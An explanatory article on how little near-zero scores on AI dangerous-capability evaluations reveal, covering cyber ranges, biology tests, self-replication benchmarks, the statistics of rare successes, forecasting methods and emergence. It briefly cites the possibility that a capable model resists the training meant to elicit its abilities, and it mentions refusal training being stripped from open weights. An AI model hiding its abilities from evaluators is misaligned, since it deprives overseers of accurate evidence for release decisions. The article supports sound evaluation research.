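# What a near-zero score on a dangerous-capability evaluation says about the next model generation

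## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why low scores are used as reassurance

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or helping someone make a pathogen. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The results affect whether a model is released and with what safeguards. A score at or near zero usually counts as good news. How much reassurance it gives, and whether any of it carries over to the next model, depends on more than the score itself.

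OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, is the safety report for the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test, VulnLMP, had the model look for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and try to turn them into working attacks. Sol worked for days at a time and found credible leads, but it never produced a complete attack. OpenAI counted this as evidence against placing Sol at "Critical", the top level of its cyber scale. Its account of the test doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how many attempts the zero covers.

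Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the successor model, Astra, had built a working chain of browser exploits (code that turns flaws into unauthorised access) in 29 hours. The chain first worked against a build that lacked some of the usual defences, but Astra adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also broke a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. The two reports' results come from different tests, because OpenAI had by then retired VulnLMP and used a setup with up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents. Nothing in the July report was false, but it soon stopped being a good guide to what OpenAI's models could do.

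### The tests

Most of these evaluations fall into three families: cyber, biology and autonomy.

The smallest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from human hacking competitions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the flag as a hidden piece of text that the solver must find and submit. In a typical web puzzle from OpenAI's set, the flag is on a machine running faulty software, and the model has to exploit the fault over a network to read the flag. The UK institute has a suite of 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step intrusion into a mock corporate network. OpenAI reported that Sol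 completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. Sol never completed Doing Life, a range of similar overall difficulty, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

Biology tests range from written questions to work at a lab bench. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. For a troubleshooting test, OpenAI had scientists write out 52 lab procedures they had used, insert an error such as a wrong way of homogenising a sample, and describe the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong. Other trials compare novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet, and the equivalent of a zero score is no measurable difference between the groups. The results of these trials depend a good deal on whether participants have to write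 instructions or carry them out. In the institute's study, novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this result alongside a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

Autonomy tests measure how far a model gets without human guidance. Many are software tasks, which evaluators sort by how long a human expert would need; the UK AI Security Institute pays particular attention to tasks of an hour or more. Others test steps in self-replication, in which a model would copy itself onto computers its developer does not control. RepliBench, the institute's benchmark for self-replication, includes tasks such as getting past a financial service's identity checks and buying computing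 power from a cloud provider.

Dangerous-capability tests share some terms. An attempt is one run at a task from a fresh start, and the UK AI Security Institute normally makes ten per task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance, using methods such as better prompts and scaffolds, larger token budgets and further training.

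Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, but real results climb more slowly than that. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 68.7% within four attempts according to OpenAI. The formula gives about 96% for four attempts. The actual figure is probably lower because Sol solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and repeated attempts help little with the tasks it almost never solves.

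Finally, a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Gekker and colleagues propose that evaluators set this threshold when they design the test, after identifying which decision the test will inform, who might do the harm, and which ability that person lacks. Disputes about what counts as dangerous do more damage after the results are known.

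### The inability argument

Under the inability argument, a low score justifies releasing a model because a model that cannot do the dangerous thing is safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example that a model too weak to pass a biology quiz could hardly help create a bioweapon. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the outlet that labs implicitly rely on low scores in this way.

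*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful version of the argument, that the system "is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Goemans and colleagues chose this argument because they consider it the simplest and best understood. The alternatives are to show that safeguards restrain a capable model, or that a capable model will reliably behave well. Their worked example starts with the risk that an AI system lets a technical person with no security expertise find and exploit flaws in national infrastructure. They translate this risk into proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, and end with a checkable result, for instance that the system did not outscore a cybersecurity apprentice. They also advise starting with the least sophisticated routes to harm, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder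 ones.

That advice is sensible, but it assumes that what is hard for people is hard for models in roughly the same order. Results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, give a small reason to doubt this. Its FrontierCyber benchmark groups challenges by predicted difficulty, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for Sol of 14% on Easy, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. The differences may be noise, but one would expect a steep drop from Easy to Hard, and there certainly wasn't one.

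The argument also needs three premises, and a low score does not establish any of them.

One condition for treating a low score as reassuring is that the test resembles the danger. Gekker and colleagues show why this is hard to achieve when testing whether a model can find software flaws. The model may remember a flaw from its training data or look it up online, but if the evaluators cut off web access, the model faces a restriction that real attackers do not. A low score is less reassuring when the test is harder than a real attack. Testing a model without human help can also make the test harder. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and a model that fails to carry out an attack alone may still supply the missing rungs. A test that is easier than a real attack is less of a worry, because failing it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the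 capability. The UK institute cautions that its ranges are simpler than real company networks, so success on them is less alarming than it would be on a real network.

Treating a low score as reassurance also assumes that the evaluators tried hard enough. One success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not bring the ability out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) recommends that developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of people performing the task, but lists ways this could miss an ability. The model might need a strategy that the demonstrators never used, there might be too little data, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Results also depend on the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute found that two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten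 percentage points.

The remaining premise is that the result will hold for as long as anyone relies on it, a period Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window. During that window, users invent new scaffolds, and anyone with the model's weights can train it further. A developer can keep monitoring the model and withdraw it if necessary, but only while the weights are secure. Alternatively, it can test the model on easier versions of the task. If the model fails those too, the developer has shown a margin of safety, which a zero on the hard version alone does not establish.

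Even supporters of the inability argument expect it to stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) says that early safety cases will probably rest on inability, and that developers will need a different argument once models cross the thresholds. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research studies how to control untrustworthy models, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction was roughly right for OpenAI's cyber work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company deployed the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, in February 2026. Sol's zero in July therefore supported only the claim that Sol fell short of Critical, not that it was harmless. In August, OpenAI could not make even that claim about Astra, writing that it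 "cannot rule out" Critical capability.

### Three claims behind one zero

Much of the confusion about low scores comes from treating one result as if it established three different claims. The most modest claim is that this model failed this test. If the evaluators ran the test properly, that claim stays true whatever happens later.

A much stronger claim is that the model would fail however anyone used it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample wording: the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No finite set of attempts can establish this directly, so the inability argument needs its premises about resemblance, effort and time. The sample also cites training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, which mixes inability with refusal, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.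 The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply strip trained refusals from a model whose weights are public.

The third claim is that the next model will fail as well. The inability argument doesn't support this, because all its premises are about the model under test. After testing OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might give different findings, and that their results did not indicate whether even the tested system was safe to release. Predicting how the next model will do requires other evidence, such as how quickly models are improving and how close the current one came to passing.

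The "next model" may be a new release, as Astra was after Sol, or a later checkpoint, which is a saved state of the same model after more training. OpenAI released a second GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and distinguishes the July and August versions only by month. The next model may also be a modified version of the old one. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better on certain security tasks. Sometimes only the scaffold improves and the weights stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering problems, by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. Someone relying on an old near-zero score can therefore be dealing with what is in effect a new generation, even though no new model has been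 announced.

### Floors and ceilings

Models of different ability can all score at the floor of a test, just as they can all score at the ceiling. On FrontierCyber, for example, neither Sol nor Astra solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier, Elite. But Irregular saw success rise between the two models from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, an improvement that the Elite results alone would not have revealed.

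Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and university exams, quantifies the loss. It treats the chance P of passing an item as a curve that rises with the test-taker's ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply it to 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. In their version, the information an item yields about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a measures how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. This information is greatest when P is one half and falls to about a twenty-fifth of that peak when P is 0.01 or 0.99. Before fitting their statistical models, they removed the items on which every language model had the same result.

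Better statistical methods cannot fix this. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a simulated exam so easy that about a quarter of the candidates answered everything correctly. Neither of two rival scoring methods could rank those candidates, because their results were identical. The same applies to a group that gets everything wrong. A floor score does provide an upper limit, since the model's ability under the test conditions is probably below the level the task demands, but it doesn't show how far below.

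## Estimating a success rate too low to observe

A model that fails a task ten times in a row may be unable to do it. It may also have a success rate of one in twenty, in which case it would still fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on the success rate, and researchers have proposed several ways to estimate rates too low to show up in a normal number of runs. All of them rely on assumptions that the failures alone can't confirm.

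### The upper limit after n failures

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same chance p, whatever happened in the other attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the harder it becomes to believe in an unbroken run of failures, and by convention statisticians stop believing at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

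p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 26% after ten failures and about 1.2% after 250. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. It gives 30% for ten attempts, which is somewhat too high, but the difference hardly matters from about thirty attempts on.

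People easily mistake the limit for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. The 26% limit means that if the true rate were above 26%, ten straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Concluding that the true rate is below 26% with 95% probability would also require some prior view of how likely different rates are.

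GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to complete the cyber range Doing Life in ten attempts is therefore compatible with a completion rate of about one in four. Readers can't calculate a limit for VulnLMP because its number of runs is undisclosed. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 failures without a success, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. That many runs is practical for quiz questions, but hardly for tasks that take a model days.

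The count of failures also has to be right. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests. An automatic grader can miss a success that comes in an unexpected form, and a small token budget can end a run that would have succeeded.

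### Repeated attempts

A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, a model fails all of 100 independent attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a problem for evaluators because attackers may make many more attempts than the testers did. The table shows which success rates a string of failures rules out, and what could still happen in 100 further attempts if the true rate were the highest one not ruled out.

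| Failures, with no successes | Upper limit on the rate | Rule of three | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

The row for 100 failures shows 95% because the upper limit is the success rate at which n failures in a row have a 5% chance. At that rate, another n attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper limit on the risk of any success in 100 attempts to 1%, a developer first needs about 30,000 failures in a row.

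These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have equal chances of success. Attempts aren't independent if their failures share a cause. If a model fails ten times because the test machine lacks a necessary program, the evaluators have in effect made only one observation, and the upper limit on its success rate after a single failure is 95%. Dependence can also make repeated attempts less dangerous than the formula suggests. If a model always solves one in a hundred tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts per task it will still have solved only 1% of them, not the 63% the formula gives.

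Mixed difficulty has a similar but milder effect. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Putting its average success rate of 35% into the pass@k formula predicts success within four attempts on 82% of tasks. Calculating the two kinds of task separately gives 69%, the same kind of shortfall as Sol's on SRE-Bench.

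When tasks vary in difficulty, however, a near-zero average can hide a task that the model sometimes completes. Suppose a model fails ten times on each of an evaluation's 25 tasks. Pooling the 250 failures gives a reassuring upper limit of 1.2% on the average success rate. But the model could have a 10% chance of success on one task and no chance on the others. Its average success rate would then be only 0.4%, and it would fail all ten attempts at the feasible task about 35% of the time. An attacker who picked that task and tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Because attackers can choose their tasks, the average may be the wrong quantity to limit.

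Milletarì and Kundu also show why extra attempts solve only part of the problem. With M tasks and N attempts on each, the variance of the average score is (τ² + v/N)/M, where τ² measures how much success rates differ between tasks and v is the average variance of a single attempt. Raising N shrinks only the v/N term. More attempts also can't correct a set of tasks that doesn't represent the ones that matter.

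### Forecasting pass@k beyond the attempts made

Evaluators can measure pass@k directly as long as k is no larger than the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in s of b attempts at a problem, they calculate the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. For larger k, they have to extrapolate.

*Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of predicting pass@k at large k from a limited number of attempts. The common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the line aren't independent, because they come from the same data, and that a power law may only hold at values of k beyond the tester's budget. In their experiments, the line sometimes rose above a 100% pass rate. They instead assume that success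 rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters to the counts of successes and failures, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. They also use more of the budget on the hardest problems, since the share of problems with very low success rates determines pass@k at large k.

The researchers tested the forecasts against existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, giving the forecasting methods only a small part of the data. The beta method came closest to the true values across models and datasets. However, it needs some successes, so it doesn't help when every attempt fails, which is when someone relying on a near-zero score would want a forecast. In that case, the best-fitting curve puts all its weight at zero, and the method predicts failure for any number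 of attempts k.

A more basic objection applies even when some attempts succeed. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates (its mean, the mean of the squares, and so on). Pass@k for k above n also depends on higher moments. Two distributions can therefore produce identical test results, however many tasks the evaluators add, and still lead to different forecasts. The exceptions are patterns of results that fit only one distribution.

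Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity using the public records of 10,000 attempts per task. They worked out what an evaluation with 16 attempts per task could have established, even with unlimited tasks of the same kind. The possible failure rates after 1,000 attempts spanned a factor of 1.5 in the narrowest of their four cases and more than 2,600 in the widest. In one case, under one convention for smoothing the recorded success rates, the beta method understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. For a dangerous capability, this error would be on the cautious side, because it makes the model look more capable than it is, but the next error could go the other way. Singh and Singh recommend publishing such forecasts next to the full range of values that the data allow.

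### Milestones and expert help

Evaluators can also get more information from each run. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for tasks that a model almost never completes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both against measured success rates.

The milestone method splits a task into stages that the model must pass in a fixed order. Evaluators start the model at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it passes. The starting point can be a solution written by a person or the result of a successful run by the model. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the stage rates:

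P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first. If a task has two stages and the model passes each one time in twenty, it completes the whole task one time in 400. A hundred full runs would then produce no successes about 78% of the time. A hundred runs at each stage would produce about five successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate of the whole task's success rate, with roughly a tenth of the variance of an estimate from full runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that, when the assumptions hold, splitting a task never increases the variance.

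When a model can't pass even a single stage, the other method brings in an expert. At each step the model produces several possible continuations, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns to them. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that looks like progress. Picking the i-th continuation counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information from the expert, which is 1 bit for the first continuation and about 3.6 for the third. To convert the bits into a success rate, evaluators multiply 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps, so picking the first continuation contributes a factor of one half and picking the third contributes one twelfth.

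The factor of one half is too low for a step where nearly every continuation would have worked. It should be close to 1, because the model didn't need the expert there. With ten such steps, the method estimates a success rate of 1 in 1,024, even if the model would almost always have finished alone.

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems, mostly adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They ran most of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the milestone method, they made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone, and they graded the full runs in two ways. When a run counted as a success only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer had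 to be right, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks.

The errors were all underestimates, because the milestone product counts only the successes that follow the prescribed route. A model can also succeed by doing the stages in another order, skipping one or finding a different solution. In debugging a large program, for instance, there may be several sensible places to start. Underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety test, because they make the model look less capable than it is. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strong natural order, which favoured the method, so the errors would probably be larger on open-ended attacks.

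The expert method did worse, with estimates that were too low on every task and had little relation to the measured rates. Neither result directly shows how accurate the methods are for success rates near one in a million, because the comparison required tasks that the models solved often enough to measure in 100 runs. Still, if a method is unreliable on tasks where researchers can check it, its estimates of rates too low to measure are hard to trust.

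### Whether a failed attempt erases progress

Milestone tests sometimes end with no success at any stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call this a clean sheet and ask what it implies about how a model would do over a long series of attempts. Their example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone.

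Forty failures jointly limit the success rates of the four stages. If those rates are equal, the highest rate compatible with these failures at 97.5% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or about 8.8%. The implication for the whole task depends on what the model loses when it fails.

If every failure sends the model back to the first stage, it has to pass four stages in a row. At a success rate of 8.8% per stage, that happens about once in 16,600 runs. Under this rule, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues certify a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the model instead keeps every stage it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. At 8.8% per stage, 185 attempts would allow about 16 successes on average, so the model would almost certainly have finished long before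 then.

Real attacks presumably fall in between. An intruder who has stolen a password still has it if the next step fails, unless the defenders notice and change it. But a failed exploit can crash the target or raise an alarm, and then much of the earlier work is lost. The same forty failures could support quite different conclusions about the risk from two attacks, so the evaluators would have to know which kind of attack they were dealing with.

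The certificate also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The stage rates in the test must be at least as high as the model's rates in actual use, at every point and whatever happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption, which can fail if the states that evaluators prepare differ from those the model reaches by itself, or if the model learns from its earlier attempts.

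Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can also underestimate the overall rate when the stages share a hidden cause. Suppose both stages of a task depend on a single piece of knowledge that the model recalls in 10% of campaigns. When it recalls it, it passes both stages, and otherwise it passes neither. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate for each stage, and multiplying these gives 1%, but the model completes the task 10% of the time. A shared cause that makes repeated attempts less useful can therefore also raise the chance of completing every stage above the product of the stage rates.

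The model behind the certificate also excludes alternative routes, which were the main reason the milestone estimates in Højmark and colleagues' test were too low. "At most 1%" is a sound result for a chain of stages with those properties, but determining whether a particular attack is such a chain is a separate and probably harder problem.

### Sampling until something succeeds

If each attempt takes little time and compute, evaluators can keep sampling until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version PassUntil. They sample answers from a model until r of them are correct, then estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the total number of samples. In practice r is 1 or 2, and they stop after 100,000 samples if they haven't found r correct answers by then.

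With r = 1, the estimate tends to be too high when success is rare, because an early lucky answer raises it so much. For a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7%. But the method still distinguishes between models that would all score zero on ordinary tests, and Hu and colleagues found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with model size.

They then used these tiny rates for prediction. They trained two series of language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and fitted the formula

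success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. On a suitable logarithmic plot this is a straight line. They fitted it to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the score of the largest. In their most accurate forecast, for a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. That figure stands in the paper's abstract, but it was the best of four. By the same method, the other errors were about 2%, 3% and 19%. The 19% error was on a task of guessing film titles from emoji, where the true rate was only 0.26%. Even that is a respectable forecast for something so rare.

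The method has several limitations. Hu and colleagues tested eight further tasks built around unusual patterns, and on three of them one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the success rate, but the formula needs an estimate of the rate itself. On the other five tasks, performance rose faster than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because random guessing already produces many successes. Their largest model was also tiny by current standards. Running time is perhaps the greatest obstacle for dangerous-capability tests. A program of a few lines is quick to generate and check 100,000 times, while a single attack on a simulated network can take a model hours or days.

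### Forecasting from the most productive prompts

A model's chance of showing a behaviour also varies with the wording of the request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than its developer tested. For each prompt they measure an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Most prompts have a very low p, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest.

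They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. For many kinds of data, the extreme values follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution. If they do so here, then among high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. After testing only 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, a developer could use this method to estimate how well the most effective of 100,000 attempts would work.

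The main experiment measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

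Although 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of roughly 3,000 or more. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 on the questions where a developer would need a forecast, which are those where no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action.

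Each line is based on only ten scores, so a few unusual prompts can tilt it considerably. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but a determined attacker changes approach after each failure. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a widely used model receives many more requests than that range covers. The forecast largely measures how often the model's refusals fail, which makes it harder to use as evidence of inability. For a long task such as a network attack, evaluators would need the success probability for each prompt, and measuring that would again require counting rare successes.

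### A precise rate for one model

Even a perfect version of any of these methods would give only the present model's success rate, with its present scaffold and token budget. Under the formula of Hu and colleagues, the next model's rate could still vary widely. Suppose evaluators know that a model's success rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. If the next model improves enough to halve the term cN^(−α), its success rate will be the square root of the old one, or 1 in 100. If the term falls by only a tenth, the new rate will be about 1 in 4,000. How much the term falls depends on how much larger the next model is and on α, which evaluators cannot work out from a single model, however many times they run it.

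## How pass-or-fail scoring hides gradual improvement

Scores on a test that counts only complete successes can stay at zero while models improve steadily over several generations, then rise sharply with the next one. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how many of the sudden jumps in language models' scores come from this kind of scoring and how many reflect sudden changes in the models. The difference matters to anyone relying on a near-zero score because gradual improvement can be measured before the first complete success, while a sudden change may leave nothing to measure beforehand.

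### The emergence dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores for such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above it. In one of the paper's examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at every size below 68 billion.

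Wei and colleagues give another example, which shows how easily people misread a floor score. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's later PaLM model kept the same basic design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that tasks models could not yet do were "prime candidates for future emergence".

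"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) examines whether scoring could explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. If a long answer earns a mark only when every part is right, small improvements can build up without raising the score. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, larger models gave the correct answers more probability even at sizes where the scores were flat. But this seemed to explain only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

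In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that apparently sudden jumps in ability are mainly due to scoring. A token is a word or part of one, here roughly a digit. Suppose a model's chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly with its size. If all L tokens in an answer must be right, accuracy is about p^L, which stays near zero for long answers until p is high. They proposed using token edit distance instead, which counts the tokens that would have to change to make the answer correct and improves roughly in line with p.

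"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, while token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, improved steadily on the same outputs. A test with n questions can't register a success rate much below 1/n. With enough questions, every model scored above chance, even when only exactly correct answers counted.

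Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics. Exact String Match requires the whole answer to be right, and Multiple Choice Grade gives a mark only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks were scored with those metrics anyway. Their rescoring experiment is better evidence, because LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they marked its answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. They also produced an apparent jump in an image-compression network, whose errors shrank steadily with size, by counting only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

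The same effect can occur without long answers or linked steps. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, gives a general form in which a pass-or-fail score is the probability that a hidden continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose Z follows a bell curve, and the pass mark is three standard deviations above the weakest model's average. If each of the next three models improves that average by one standard deviation, the four pass rates are 0.1%, 2.3%, 16% and 50%.

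Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage existed only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### A task of 32 steps

Cyber attacks and other long tasks have the same structure as long sums. If a task has k steps, each step succeeds with probability q regardless of the others, and one mistake ruins the attempt, then

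chance of completing the task = q^k

The table applies this to a task of 32 steps with ten attempts per model.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Expected successes in ten attempts | Chance that all ten fail | Average steps passed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% | 0.06 | 95% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 0.3 | 71% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 1.9 | 12% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 5.2 | 0.06% | 23 |

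The most likely results for the four models are zero, zero, two and five successes out of ten. Going from 85% to 90% removes a third of the model's mistakes, but the pass-or-fail score probably won't show it. Going from 95% to 98% is a smaller step in percentage points, but it takes the model from succeeding occasionally to having a better than even chance of success.

Ten straight failures on a 32-step task put an upper limit of 26% on a model's completion rate, which rules out only per-step success rates above about 96%. If a model is just below that limit, a successor that makes half as many mistakes would complete about half its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step range The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 98.9% per step.

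Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and ask how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(q)

When s is one half, a model that succeeds on 98% of steps can complete a task of about 34 steps. At 99% the length is 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length. Gains that look like diminishing returns on a test of single steps can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model completes.

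### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared scores with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text used to train it. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints saved during training on twelve sets of questions. At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. On eight sets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

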